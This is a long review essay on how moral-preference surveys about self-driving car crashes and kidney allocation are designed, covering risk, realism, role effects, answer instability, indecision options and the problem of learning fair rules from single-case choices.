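"Binary" and "trolley-style" describe different faults in surveys like the Moral Machine, though critics often use the words together. A survey is binary if it allows only two answers. It is trolley-style if its scenario is stylised, so that the deaths are certain, the car can identify the victims, and the people have no history. A survey can have one fault without the other. For example, the war dilemma by Guzmán and colleagues offered up to seven options in some versions but presented every death as certain.

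In the doctoral thesis *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel (2024) reports that almost every critical discussion of these surveys complains that they leave out risk. A real car can't predict exactly how a wet road will affect its braking or whether a frail pedestrian will survive a collision. Some philosophers suspect that people judge risky actions in a categorically different way from actions whose results are certain. If so, researchers could learn little about how people judge choices on real roads by asking about deaths that are certain.

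### When a collision is only likely

In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) kept the two options but replaced the certain deaths with chances of a collision. In their first experiment, a pedestrian suddenly appears in front of a self-driving car. The car can brake in its lane and perhaps hit the pedestrian, or brake while swerving and perhaps hit a bystander on the pavement. The chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%. Some of the 872 participants were told that the chance of hitting the bystander was 50%, while others were told that the car could not estimate it.

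If both collisions would be equally bad, staying in the lane causes less expected harm when the pedestrian's risk is 20%, and swerving causes less when it is 80%. According to *To crash or swerve?* (2018), a summary from the Society for Risk Analysis, more than 85% of participants wanted the car to stay in its lane, and about 70% did when the bystander's risk was unknown. Nobody chose to swerve when the risk was 20% for the pedestrian and 50% for the bystander, and people still found staying more acceptable when both risks were 50%.

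Meder and colleagues concluded that people consider staying in lane and braking a reasonable default, even when it doesn't minimise expected harm. But choices varied considerably with the stated risks, so the 85% figure does not measure support for staying in lane when the pedestrian's risk was 80%.

People may like this default because it follows the ordinary rules of driving and keeps the car easier to control. They may also think a bystander on the pavement has a stronger claim to safety than someone in the road. The experiment can't separate these reasons, because swerving always endangered the person on the pavement. People's reluctance to endanger that person seems to have limits. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, put people in a virtual-reality car and found them willing to drive onto the pavement to save more lives.

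Whether the car stayed on course had almost no effect on respondents' choices in the Moral Machine, but the brakes had failed there, so staying in the lane did nothing to prevent the deaths. In the other survey the brakes worked, so staying in the lane was also an attempt to stop in time. "Stay" and "swerve" therefore described quite different choices in the two surveys.

In a second experiment, 766 people learned the outcome and then judged what the car should have done. If the car had stayed in its lane, their judgements were the same whether or not it had hit someone. If it had swerved, about 40% preferred swerving when it had hit no one, but fewer than 20% did when it had hit someone. A manufacturer whose cars swerve can therefore expect people to judge the decision partly by how it happened to turn out. A scenario with certain deaths can't show this effect, because each decision has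 only one possible outcome.

### From certain deaths to small risks

In *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) tested whether risk changes moral judgements by adding it to the trolley problem in small steps. Across three studies, 1,011 US residents each answered one dilemma. When the five people on the track were certain to die, 92% wanted to divert the trolley towards one person. When the five had a 1% chance of escaping, 91% did. Support fell gradually as that chance rose to 20%, 50% and 80%, but at 80%, 49% still wanted to divert the trolley.

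That even split is roughly what we would expect if people care about the expected number of deaths. With an 80% chance of escape, turning the trolley leads to 1 expected death, and so does leaving it on course (0.2 × 5 = 1). With a 50% chance, leaving it on course leads to 2.5 expected deaths, so somebody who wanted only to minimise expected deaths would still turn it. But support for turning it had already fallen at 50%, which suggests that some people give extra weight to the chance that nobody will die.

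The third study replaced the trolley with an empty self-driving car that had to endanger either one road worker or five. The chance of an accident was always 1% for the single worker and ranged from 1% down to 0.2% for the group. When the chances were equal, 90% of participants put the single worker at risk, and this share fell as the group's chance fell, in the same way as before. So people's views about the number of victims carried over from certain deaths on a track to small risks on a road. This is evidence against the suspicion that adding risk abruptly changes moral judgement, at least where the victims differ only in number.

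Krügel and Uhl (2024) later turned to ordinary driving in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, an article with the same title as the thesis. They showed each of 1,807 people in Germany a self-driving car between two other road users. Participants moved the car left or right in 99 small steps. They knew that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and that the car was more likely to hit the closer road user. The middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a collision.

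When each neighbouring car held one person, participants put the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. When one held more people, participants moved the self-driving car towards the emptier one, by about two steps for each extra passenger. On average, people accepted a slightly higher chance of a crash to make the deadliest crash less likely. A car that only tried to avoid collisions would stay in the middle. Krügel and Uhl cite patents from Google and Waymo for rules that could also account for severity, in which a car multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability and compares the results.

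Some participants imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, and moving it away from the middle put them in more danger. They positioned the car no differently from people who saw an empty one. In a follow-up survey, 92% of 108 people correctly said that the middle was safest, so a misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the lack of difference.

The result seems to conflict with Bonnefon and colleagues' finding that people don't want to buy cars that would sacrifice them. Krügel and Uhl compare the situation to rescuing a child from a burning building, which more people might attempt if they had some chance of surviving. That explanation is plausible, but the German survey also asked where the car should drive, not which car people would buy. Offering 99 steps instead of two options may have contributed too.

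### How the crash looks

A scenario can also be unrealistic in its presentation. Clicking on a drawing at home is very different from seeing a child step in front of the car, so people might choose differently. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) tested this with six versions of the same task.

| Equipment | What participants saw | Time to decide |
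|---|---|---|
| Desktop screen | Text and simple symbols | Unlimited |
| Desktop screen | A three-dimensional street | Unlimited |
| Virtual-reality headset | Text and simple symbols | 4.4 seconds |
| Virtual-reality headset | A three-dimensional street | 4.0 seconds |
| Virtual-reality headset | Text and simple symbols | 1.6 seconds |
| Virtual-reality headset | A three-dimensional street | 1.2 seconds |

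The first study had 85 participants and compared the four slower versions. The second had 93 participants and compared the four headset versions. In each trial, participants chose which of two obstacles to spare. In the trials with human victims, they spared females about 60% of the time, children about 90% and elderly people about 10%. These rates differed little between versions.

The preference for children did not weaken when people saw the street through a headset, as it should have if they favoured children only because they were clicking on symbols. This is evidence against the complaint about realism, and the Moral Machine's simple presentation may therefore have distorted its results less than critics feared.

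Most of the study's participants were university students, and the estimates were too imprecise to show whether the headset itself changed preferences about age. Every version had two options and an unavoidable collision, so the study did not test the effect of adding a third answer or making the outcome uncertain. Earlier experiments with classic trolley problems had found large differences between responses in text and in virtual reality. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that those problems involve conflicts between moral principles, whereas traffic dilemmas mostly require people to compare victims.

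Two results did change. In the second study, participants spared the elderly more often on the three-dimensional street than in the text version. Some said they needed longer to tell elderly people from younger adults in the three-dimensional version, so age may have mattered less because it was harder to see. A real car may also have trouble telling them apart. When participants had less than two seconds to decide, their choices depended less on age, as one would expect if they made more mistakes.

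In a driving-simulator study by Samuel et al. (2020), drivers with about two seconds to react often failed to make the utilitarian choice, the one that does the least total harm. Some may not have had time to take in the scene and steer. Even those who chose deliberately might want a car to choose differently, since engineers decide how it will behave long before a crash.

### Passenger, pedestrian or observer

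The Moral Machine didn't assign visitors a role in the scene. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, adapted its pictures to test whether a person's role affects their decision. In their first study, a car had to kill either its one passenger or one pedestrian. Participants imagined that they were the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer, and had either five or thirty seconds to decide.

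| Condition | Chose to kill the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Imagined being the passenger | 32.4% |
| Imagined being an observer | 30.7% |
| Imagined being the pedestrian | 22.8% |
| Had thirty seconds | 36.5% |
| Had five seconds | 21.5% |

People favoured their own side somewhat, but most would kill the passenger even when they imagined being that passenger. Frank and colleagues say that participants who imagined being the passenger and those who imagined being the pedestrian were both more selfish than observers. The difference was less than two percentage points for passengers, so nearly all of the shift came from those who imagined being the pedestrian. The gap between passengers and pedestrians was similar in their next three studies. In another experiment, *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, perspective affected judgements of human drivers when passengers'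 lives were set against pedestrians', but not judgements of self-driving cars.

The effect of the time limit is harder to interpret. Sütfeld and colleagues found no clear difference between a limit of about four seconds and unlimited time, but Frank and colleagues found a large difference between limits of five and thirty seconds. Frank and colleagues also excluded anyone in the thirty-second group who answered within seven seconds. This removed people who naturally decide quickly from that group but not from the five-second group, so the groups may have differed in more than their time limits. Without the exclusion, random assignment would have made the comparison fairer.

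In the second study, the car was already heading for a barrier that would kill the passenger, and it could spare the passenger only by swerving and killing the pedestrian. This change did not significantly affect whom people spared, so participants in the first study had not simply preferred swerving. Staying on course again mattered little when it didn't involve braking.

### Everyday driving

Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević proposed studying ordinary traffic instead of crashes that force a choice of victim. They use the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, according to which people judge an event by the character of the person who acts, whether the action follows a rule, and how it turns out. Researchers can vary each of these factors separately in a short story and ask how acceptable the driver's conduct was.

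Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, did this in two studies. In one story, a mother driving her child to school reaches a yellow light. She is either caring or abusive, she either stops or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school after a minor collision. Unlike the characters in the Moral Machine, this driver has a history and a reason to hurry.

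In the first study, 457 professional ethicists rated such stories from 1 to 10. Some read the stories and others watched animated clips. The table shows how much the average rating changed when each part of the story was good instead of bad.

| Part of the story | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's character | +1.06 | +3.72 |
| Obeying the traffic rule | −1.37 | +1.66 |
| Avoiding a collision | +1.97 | +0.13 |

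Readers rated drivers who broke the rule more highly than those who obeyed it, while viewers did the opposite. Cecchini and colleagues have no firm explanation. Readers may have imagined circumstances that excused a minor offence. However, an earlier study with similar texts did not find this reversal, so the result may not be reliable.

Presentation mattered far more here than it did for Sütfeld and colleagues, whose text and virtual street both presented two bare figures and little else. A clip of an abusive parent can be so striking that viewers pay little attention to whether the car later hits something. Adding detail makes a scenario more realistic, but it also gives the presentation more ways to influence the answer.

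In the second study, 146 students watched clips on a 360-degree screen. Character again had the largest effect, at 3.27 points on their personal ratings, compared with 0.88 for obeying the rule and 0.73 for avoiding a collision. The implication for a self-driving car, which has no character, is unclear. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that gentle braking or courtesy at a junction might serve as an equivalent, but all their stories were about human drivers. Participants also rated conduct after it had happened, and those ratings don't settle what a car should do when its options conflict.

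### What a stylised case can show

Some critics object that trolley-style crashes hardly ever happen. Davnall argued in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019) that, given what a car can know and how tyres grip the road, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving. According to Krügel, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that a crash could be unavoidable while the car still had enough control to choose a victim. If these critics are right, engineers may never need a rule for choosing between a man and a woman. But Bergmann and colleagues point out that an instruction to brake and stay in lane is itself an ethical position.

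Defenders reply that a stylised case is meant to isolate one factor, as a laboratory experiment does, rather than to forecast a crash. If two victims differ only in age and people favour the child, age must have influenced them. It would be much harder to tell which detail had influenced their answer in a realistic scenario with ice, a skidding lorry and a half-hidden pedestrian.

This defence supports conclusions about whether a factor influences people's choices, and in which direction, when other things are equal. It doesn't show how much the factor would matter on a real road, or that people want it in the car's decision rule. Researchers could infer how much it would matter on the road only if its effect stayed much the same as circumstances changed, and they have to check this separately for each factor.

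The number of victims affects people's choices in both certain and risky scenarios, since Krügel and Uhl found the same pattern with a trolley and with small risks from a car. The preference for staying on course has not proved as stable, because it seems to depend on whether the car can brake. The preference for sparing children was similar on a screen and in a virtual-reality headset, but participants never had to decide what a car should do when it was unsure whom it would hit. A survey could test whether the preference holds under that uncertainty by saying that the car is only 70% sure that the pedestrian is a child.

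## Indecision and answers that change over time

The Moral Machine couldn't show whether people would repeat their answers. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their details, so someone who always clicked on the left would have given inconsistent answers.

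Thirty people were recruited for the first study and 82 for the second, but many dropped out. The results come from those who answered at least half of the questions, 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

In the second study, three of the six repeated pairs had an obvious answer, which nearly everyone gave. The other three were controversial. In one of them, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. The second would gain twenty years, but had waited only three years and had no dependents. They also differed in weight and in how much they could work after the transplant. Answers split 53% to 47%.

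### How stable the answers were

Boerstler and colleagues measured how stable each person's answers were for each pair of patients. The stability score is the share of answers that match the person's more common answer, so someone who chose the first patient 8 times out of 10 would score 80%.

The lowest possible score is 50%, but a person who tossed a coin every time would usually score higher, because ten tosses often don't split five and five. For an even number of repeats *n*, a coin-tosser's average score is

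1/2 + C(*n*, *n*/2) / 2^(*n*+1)

where C(*n*, *n*/2) is the number of ways to pick half of the *n* answers. This gives 62% for 10 repeats and 59% for 20.

| Repeated pairs | Most times a person saw each pair | Average stability | Average for a coin-tosser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study One, the one pair that proved controversial | 10 | 89.7% | 62% |
| Study Two, obvious answer | 20 | 99.0% to 99.6% | 59% |
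| Study Two, controversial | 20 | 85.8% to 87.9% | 59% |

On controversial pairs, people therefore departed from their usual answer 10% to 14% of the time, although the paper's abstract says 10% to 18%. A score of 86% to 88% is only about two-thirds of the way from coin-tossing to complete consistency.

The averages also combine people who differed widely in consistency. For each controversial pair in Study Two, 15 to 23 of the fifty or so participants gave the same answer every time, while eight or nine gave their more common answer less than 70% of the time. Nearly nine in ten people answering 20 repeats by coin toss would also fall below 70%. A survey that asks each question once could not distinguish the participants with firm views from those whose answers were close to guesses.

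Most surveys that check stability ask a question only twice. The averages and spreads in Study Two suggest that a person asked twice about the same controversial pair would change their answer about 20% of the time, which is a better figure to compare with research on sacrificial dilemmas. According to Boerstler and colleagues, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) found in *How Stable Are Moral Judgments?* that 8% to 20% of participants reversed their view on whether someone should sacrifice some people to save others. Those dilemmas ask whether to act or do nothing, while the kidney question asks which of two patients to help, so instability doesn't seem to be limited to either kind of question.

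### Why people change their answers

Carelessness explains little of this instability, since the same people's answers were over 99% stable on the obvious pairs. In Study Two, they also had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On the controversial pairs, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took 11 to 14 seconds on average, compared with 9 or 10 for the usual choice.

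The amount of information doesn't explain the instability either. People were 99% stable on one obvious pair even though its patients differed in all five features, as did the patients in every controversial pair.

The best explanation for changing answers is that some choices are close calls. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers to calculate a priority score for every patient. On controversial pairs, people's answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer, with a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the gap in scores. This correlation is partly circular, because the repeated answers helped determine the scores, and repeatedly switching between two patients pulls their scores together.

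A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), avoided that problem by estimating each person's priorities without using the repeated pairs. Its 404 participants, who had each completed three to five sessions of kidney choices, were still less stable on close calls. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

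Nearly everyone answers an obvious pair the same way, so the answer reveals almost nothing about a person's priorities. A close call reveals much more about how the person weighs years of life against years of waiting, but a single answer is least reliable when the choice is close.

### A changed mind or noise

A person may also give different answers because she has changed her mind. The stability score can't show this. Suppose two people judge the same pair twice in each of four sessions:

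| Respondent | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes her mind once | A, A | A, A | B, B | B, B | 50% |
| Answers at random | A, B | A, A | B, B | A, B | 50% |

Comparing repeated answers within a session with those from different sessions can distinguish a person who changes her mind from one who answers at random. The first never contradicts herself within a session, while the second does so about as often within sessions as between them. Both research teams repeated pairs within sessions, which makes this comparison possible, but their stability scores pool all the repeats.

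Even a clear difference between sessions could come from a passing mood. A lasting change of view should make a person's answers drift further from her original ones as time passes. Keswani and colleagues looked for this drift by fitting a separate model to each session. The models agreed less when more time separated the sessions, but the correlation was only −0.12. Among the least stable people, models fitted to one session also became worse at predicting later answers in three out of four tests. Constant noise in those people's answers would have kept the error high but flat. This is some evidence of drift, although growing boredom could have had the same effect, and five sessions took only about eight days on average.

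Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a model to each session and concluded that people change how they decide from one session to the next. In Study Two, models fitted to two sessions from the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs. For a simulated person who followed fixed rules perfectly, the models agreed on only 89%, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model exactly. But a person with fixed priorities who answered close cases inconsistently would also fall short of 89%, so the nine-point gap doesn't show that anyone's priorities changed.

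Models of different people agreed on 73% of pairs, almost as often as models of the same person did. This is not a fair comparison of how consistent people are with one another and with themselves, because the models of different people each used all of a person's sessions, while the models of the same person each used only one.

A lasting change in someone's answers may still be a poor guide to what they want. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, people with stable answers came to rely more on whichever feature mattered most to them. A kidney-allocation system should follow their later answers if practice helped them work out their priorities, but their earlier ones if they grew tired and stopped reading about the other features. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which happened from choices alone, and that they also need to ask people for their reasons.

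### Indifference and conflict

People may also switch between two patients because they don't prefer either. Flanigan and Si distinguish two such states. In indifference, nothing strongly favours either option, as when a trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. In conflict, strong reasons support each option, as in their case of the mother and the thousand strangers.

Their model separately adds up the weights of a person's reasons for giving the kidney to each patient. Call the total *s*₁ for the first patient and *s*₂ for the second. The person is indifferent if *s*₁ + *s*₂ falls below a threshold. She is in conflict if the sum reaches the threshold but the difference between *s*₁ and *s*₂ is less than a set fraction of the sum. Flanigan and Si set both the threshold and the fraction at 0.25 in some of their simulations. The values of *s*₁ and *s*₂ below are invented, and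 the last column uses the noise level from the same simulations.

| State | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | Sum | Difference | Chance of choosing the first patient in a Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 62% |
| Conflict | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 62% |
| Clear preference | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 98% |

Indifference and conflict have the same percentage here because the difference is the same, but a machine may need to respond to them differently. An indifferent person should be content with either patient, while someone in conflict may want a doctor or a committee to decide. To tell the two apart, a researcher could improve one option slightly, such as by adding a year to the first patient's expected gain. That may be enough to make an indifferent person choose that patient, but someone torn between strong reasons will probably stay undecided.

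### When people can flip a coin

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens to indecision when a survey doesn't allow it. They gave 62 people 15 choices about which patient should get a kidney, with the option of flipping a coin, while another 60 people had to pick a patient. The first group chose the coin flip in 275 of 930 answers (30%).

If undecided people choose at random when they have to pick, the coin votes should split evenly between the two patients, which would have given the more popular patient in each pair 77% of the first group's votes. In the group without a coin, the more popular patients received 83%. Assuming the two groups held similar views, the people in that group who would have flipped a coin must have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time.

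In one extreme case, 35 of the 62 people who could flip a coin did so, yet 54 of the 60 who had to pick a patient chose the same one. Almost everyone who wanted a coin toss seems to have had the same second choice, much as most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted equal treatment but saved the woman if they had to choose. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who differ only in that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. Most people would flip a coin, but if forced to choose, they overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker. A system trained on the forced answers would treat one extra drink a week as a good reason to deny somebody a kidney.

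The coin changed how strong the preference appeared to be, but not which patient was more popular in any of the 15 pairs.

To find out why people are undecided, McElfresh and colleagues turned several explanations into mathematical models. They fitted the models to the answers of 106 people who each judged 40 pairs and flipped the coin at least once.

| When a person flips the coin, according to the model | People for whom the model fitted best |
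|---|---|
| The patients seem about equally deserving | 29 |
| Both patients seem very deserving | 22 |
| One patient seems much more deserving | 11 |
| Neither patient seems deserving enough | 8 |
| Neither patient is better in every respect | 0 |

A neural network was the best fit for 30 of the others, but it does not explain their indecision. Simpler models fitted the remaining six. No single explanation covers everyone, so counting every coin flip as a tie would misrepresent many people. The ranking of the models is less certain, because the researchers fitted each person's model to only 20 answers and several models fitted almost equally well.

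The zero in the last row is weak evidence against conflict, because in that model a person chooses only when one patient is better on all three of age, drinking and dependents, and few people are that strict. Flanigan and Si describe their own version of conflict as a mixture of the models in the first two rows, which fitted best for nearly half of the participants.

The answer "flip a coin" is also a way of allocating the kidney, so both someone who can't decide and someone who firmly believes that a lottery is the fair method would choose it. "These patients are equal to me", "I am torn" and "a lottery would be fairest" would work better as separate answers.

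Language models can answer such surveys too, but their answers are evidence about the models, not people. In *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026), 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing two values, and did so in 48% to 100% of comparisons. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), by contrast, models hardly ever expressed indecision between two patients, however the researchers worded the option, and did so far less often than human respondents.

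### Simulating the cost of forced answers

No experiment with real people has measured how wrong a machine would be if it learned from undecided people's forced answers, because researchers would need to know what those people truly want. Flanigan and Si instead simulated 40 people, each with known weights on five features of the candidates for a scarce resource. A learning program asked the simulated people to compare pairs of candidates and estimated each person's weights with a Bradley-Terry model. The simulated people judged each case separately and had no preferences about the rule as a whole.

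When they were undecided, they had to choose in one of three ways. The table shows how much worse the program's final choices were than the best available ones, as a share of the gap between the best and worst candidates.

| How undecided artificial people chose | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important feature that clearly favoured one candidate | 1.1% | 17% |
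| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small because slightly wrong weights usually still lead to a good candidate. The worst-case losses matter more in a kidney programme, where each bad choice affects a particular patient. The estimated weights were also further off than one would expect from the average losses, with errors of 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Publishing such weights as a record of what people value would mislead readers even if the machine mostly chose well.

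Flanigan and Si also let the artificial people say they were undecided. The program then needed considerably fewer questions to learn their weights, even when a single "undecided" answer covered both indifference and conflict.

For example, suppose a person cares only about years of life gained, with weight *w*, and years of waiting, with weight 1 − *w*. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first patient is 0.6 better on years gained, and the second is 0.4 better on waiting, so *s*₁ = 0.6*w* and *s*₂ = 0.4(1 − *w*). If she has to choose and picks the first patient, then 0.6*w* is greater than 0.4(1 − *w*), which means only that *w* is above 0.4. If she reports a conflict, the difference between *s*₁ and *s*₂ must be less than a quarter of their sum, which puts *w* between about 0.29 and 0.53, a narrower range than the choice gives.

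This calculation assumes that she answers without noise and that the program is given her threshold for conflict. Flanigan and Si allowed for noise and tested a version that had to estimate the thresholds. But their simulated people used the undecided answer exactly as the model assumes. Real people might use it to avoid an unpleasant question, and then the program could infer much less from it about their weights.

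The artificial people also kept the same weights throughout. The program used earlier answers to choose the most informative next question, so if someone changed their mind, it would be relying on outdated answers. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people whose preferences changed partway through. When the change was drastic and there were many features to weigh, this method worked no better than asking random questions, and sometimes worse. A survey that selects its questions this way should therefore repeat some of the early ones on a later day to check whether the answers have changed.

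## Judging single cases and judging the whole rule

The simulated people in Flanigan and Si's tests judged every case on its own. Real people may also care about what a machine does across all its cases. Suppose a food bank's software must send a lorry-load of food to one of two pantries. Someone who wants no pantry to go short can't choose until she knows where the earlier loads went.

A car manufacturer has to decide in advance what thousands of cars will do in every crash, but a forced-choice question covers only one crash. Researchers can build a rule from many such answers only if people's views about the rule are the sum of their views about the individual cases.

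A person can judge a single case one way and the whole rule another without making a mistake. For example, she may choose to save a woman over a man in a single crash because nothing else distinguishes the two, but still oppose a rule of always saving women because it would put every man at greater risk each time he crosses the road.

### Choosing between two cars

In their third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to choose between self-driving cars that followed different rules. 89.9% preferred to allow on the road a car that decided by the structure of the situation, for example by saving more people or by not swerving, over one that also considered the victims' age, sex and status.

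The forced choices in Bigman and Gray's first study were about how to program cars in general, so they don't provide a matching test of single cases.

The third study also made participants choose between two rules. Anyone who thought a car shouldn't count victims, or who wanted no self-driving cars at all, still had to pick one. The 89.9% therefore measures preference between these two cars, not how many people found the preferred one acceptable.

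### Priorities that depend on other cases

Flanigan and Si describe what a person wants from a rule as a set of priorities. Each priority gives every possible rule *F* a score, *u*(*F*). Let *F*ₓ→ᵧ be the rule that produces output *y* in situation *x* and otherwise behaves like *F*. A priority is inseparable for a choice between *y* and *z* in situation *x* if there are two rules, *F* and *G*, such that

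*u*(*F*ₓ→ᵧ) > *u*(*F*ₓ→𝓏) but *u*(*G*ₓ→ᵧ) < *u*(*G*ₓ→𝓏)

In words, *y* is better if the machine behaves like *F* in all other cases, but *z* is better if it behaves like *G*. Saving the larger group is not an inseparable priority, because someone who wants this will prefer saving three people to saving one, whatever the car does in other crashes. Three familiar ideas of fairness are different:

| Priority | What the person wants | What she must know to judge one case |
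|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Each group gets a set share of the benefits or harms | How much each group gets in other cases |
| Egalitarianism | Nobody gets too little in the long run | Who is worst off across the other cases |
| Equal treatment | People who differ only in a protected trait, such as sex, get the same treatment | What the machine does in the matching case |

Whether a car treats the sexes equally depends on what it does across cases. Suppose it must choose between a man and a child in one crash, and between a woman and the same child in another. It can treat the sexes equally by saving the adult in both crashes or the child in both. Someone who cares only about equal treatment therefore has no answer to a question about the man and the child alone. Paulo and colleagues' definition of impartiality also compares cases, requiring the car to make the same manoeuvre in two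 situations that differ only in the victims' sex.

### Two crashes and four rules

Flanigan and Si prove their results with a small example in which a rule hands out two goods to two people. To adapt it to cars, suppose there are only two types of crash, equally common. In the first, a man is in the car's path and a woman is on the pavement. In the second, they have swapped places. In each type, the car either stays on course or swerves, so there are four possible rules.

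| Rule | Dies when the man is in the path | Dies when the woman is in the path | Women's share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay on course | Man | Woman | 50% |
| Always swerve | Woman | Man | 50% |
| Always save the woman | Man | Man | 0% |
| Always save the man | Woman | Woman | 100% |

Consider a respondent who only wants men and women to die equally often. She accepts the first two rules and rejects the last two.

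A researcher now asks her about the first type of crash alone. She wants the car to kill the man in one type and the woman in the other, so her answer depends on what the car will do in the second type. The researcher hasn't told her that, so she has no answer. She has the same problem when the researcher asks about the second type alone.

If she clicks at random, a Bradley-Terry model will give the two victims equal scores in each crash. A program that learns from her answers will treat her as indifferent among all four rules, and if it then picks one at random, it has a 50% chance of picking a rule she rejects. Letting her report indecision doesn't solve this, because two undecided answers are also compatible with all four rules.

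The result is worse if she has even a slight preference between the victims. Suppose equal deaths make up 90% of what she cares about and saving women makes up the other 10%. Her score for a rule is

*U* = 0.9 × (1 if men and women die equally often, otherwise 0) + 0.1 × (share of crashes in which the woman survives)

Always staying on course and always swerving both score 0.95. Always saving the woman scores 0.10, and always saving the man scores 0. But when she judges each crash on its own, her reasons for wanting equal deaths cancel out, and her slight preference for women makes her lean towards saving the woman both times. The program's model of her therefore includes only a preference for saving women, and the program chooses the rule that always does so, which scores 0.10 instead of 0.95. The model fits her answers perfectly, so the researcher has no warning that anything is wrong.

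Asking her more questions of this kind wouldn't help. Flanigan and Si prove that when the reasons a priority gives cancel out exactly in every case, no number of comparisons between single cases can reveal its weight. Her answers would show the same pattern whether equal deaths made up 50% or 99% of what she cares about. She might answer less consistently at 99%, because her remaining preference would be weaker, but a researcher couldn't tell that apart from carelessness.

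Other inseparable priorities do affect people's answers, but in a misleading way. Suppose another respondent wants women to survive in 55% of crashes. She scores each rule as −2(*p* − 0.55)², where *p* is the share of crashes in which the woman survives. Always staying on course and always swerving each score −0.005, always saving the woman scores −0.405, and always saving the man scores −0.605.

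In the first type of crash, saving the woman raises the score by 0.60 if the man survives in the second type, and lowers it by 0.40 if the woman survives there. If the respondent gives both possibilities equal weight, she will say that the car should save the woman in both types of crash. The program will again save women every time, although she wanted something close to an even split.

### How far the example reaches

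The proof assumes that people give no special weight to any particular guess about what the car does elsewhere, but real respondents may well favor one. Someone who assumes that the car's other crashes mostly kill men might say that it should kill the woman in this one, to even things out. A researcher who took that answer at face value would wrongly conclude that the respondent values women's lives less than men's.

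Telling respondents what the car does in its other crashes is a practical remedy only when there are few types of crash. With two types, the first respondent can answer at once that the car should kill the man in the first type if she learns that it will kill the woman in the second. With 20 types, there are over a million possible rules, too many to describe to her.

Offering a coin toss as an answer would also help her. Flanigan and Si focus on rules that don't involve chance, but a car that tossed a coin in every crash would kill men and women equally often in the long run, so she could have chosen that answer both times and got what she wanted. The respondent who wants 55% would need a weighted coin, which surveys don't usually offer.

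It is also unclear how many people have such priorities about cars. Flanigan and Si cite research showing that people care about fair shares and fair procedures, but their results about inseparable priorities are mathematical. If most people judge crashes mainly by the number of victims, asking about single cases may miss little. It probably misses more with food banks or donated organs, where the same people or groups compete repeatedly and it is natural to ask who has gone without.

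### When people judge a rule in the abstract

One problem with asking people directly about rules is that a rule can sound like a slogan, which makes it easier to give the respectable answers that Awad and colleagues warned about. *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (2021), a study of how people think services should be allocated, gives the example of dating websites, where users are likely to say on questionnaires that they have no racial preferences but show strong ones in their behaviour.

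A biased person may sincerely want a car without her bias, so her behaviour isn't necessarily the better guide for a machine. But if she only wants to look unbiased, her answer about the rule is weak evidence of what she would accept.

The study also separates questions that prompt people to think about fairness from questions that only ask who "should" get a service, because the first kind may lead people to repeat what institutions expect of them. A survey about cars could reduce this risk by describing what each car does without words such as "fair" or "equal".

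People may also fail to foresee what a rule will do. Suppose a car stays on course unless swerving would save more people. If a child is in its path and a pensioner is on the pavement, it will kill the child. Some of the 89.9% who preferred a car that ignores personal features may not have pictured this crash, while others may have pictured it and still thought that cars shouldn't choose between people by age. Bigman and Gray's result doesn't show how many were in each group.

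Some evidence suggests that people answer abstract and concrete questions differently. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) describes research from 2020 in which respondents preferred different principles for distributing resources depending on whether the scenario was abstract or came with concrete examples. Neither answer is necessarily the more considered one, because respondents can overlook the victims in an abstract question and focus entirely on a single victim in a concrete one.

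### Showing people what a rule does

Researchers can make a rule more concrete by simulating it and showing people the results. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Vossler and colleagues (2023) did this with 25 policies for allocating critical-care beds during the Covid-19 pandemic, using British data from April to July 2020. Each policy scored patients by their age and how long they had waited, and gave the beds to those with the highest scores.

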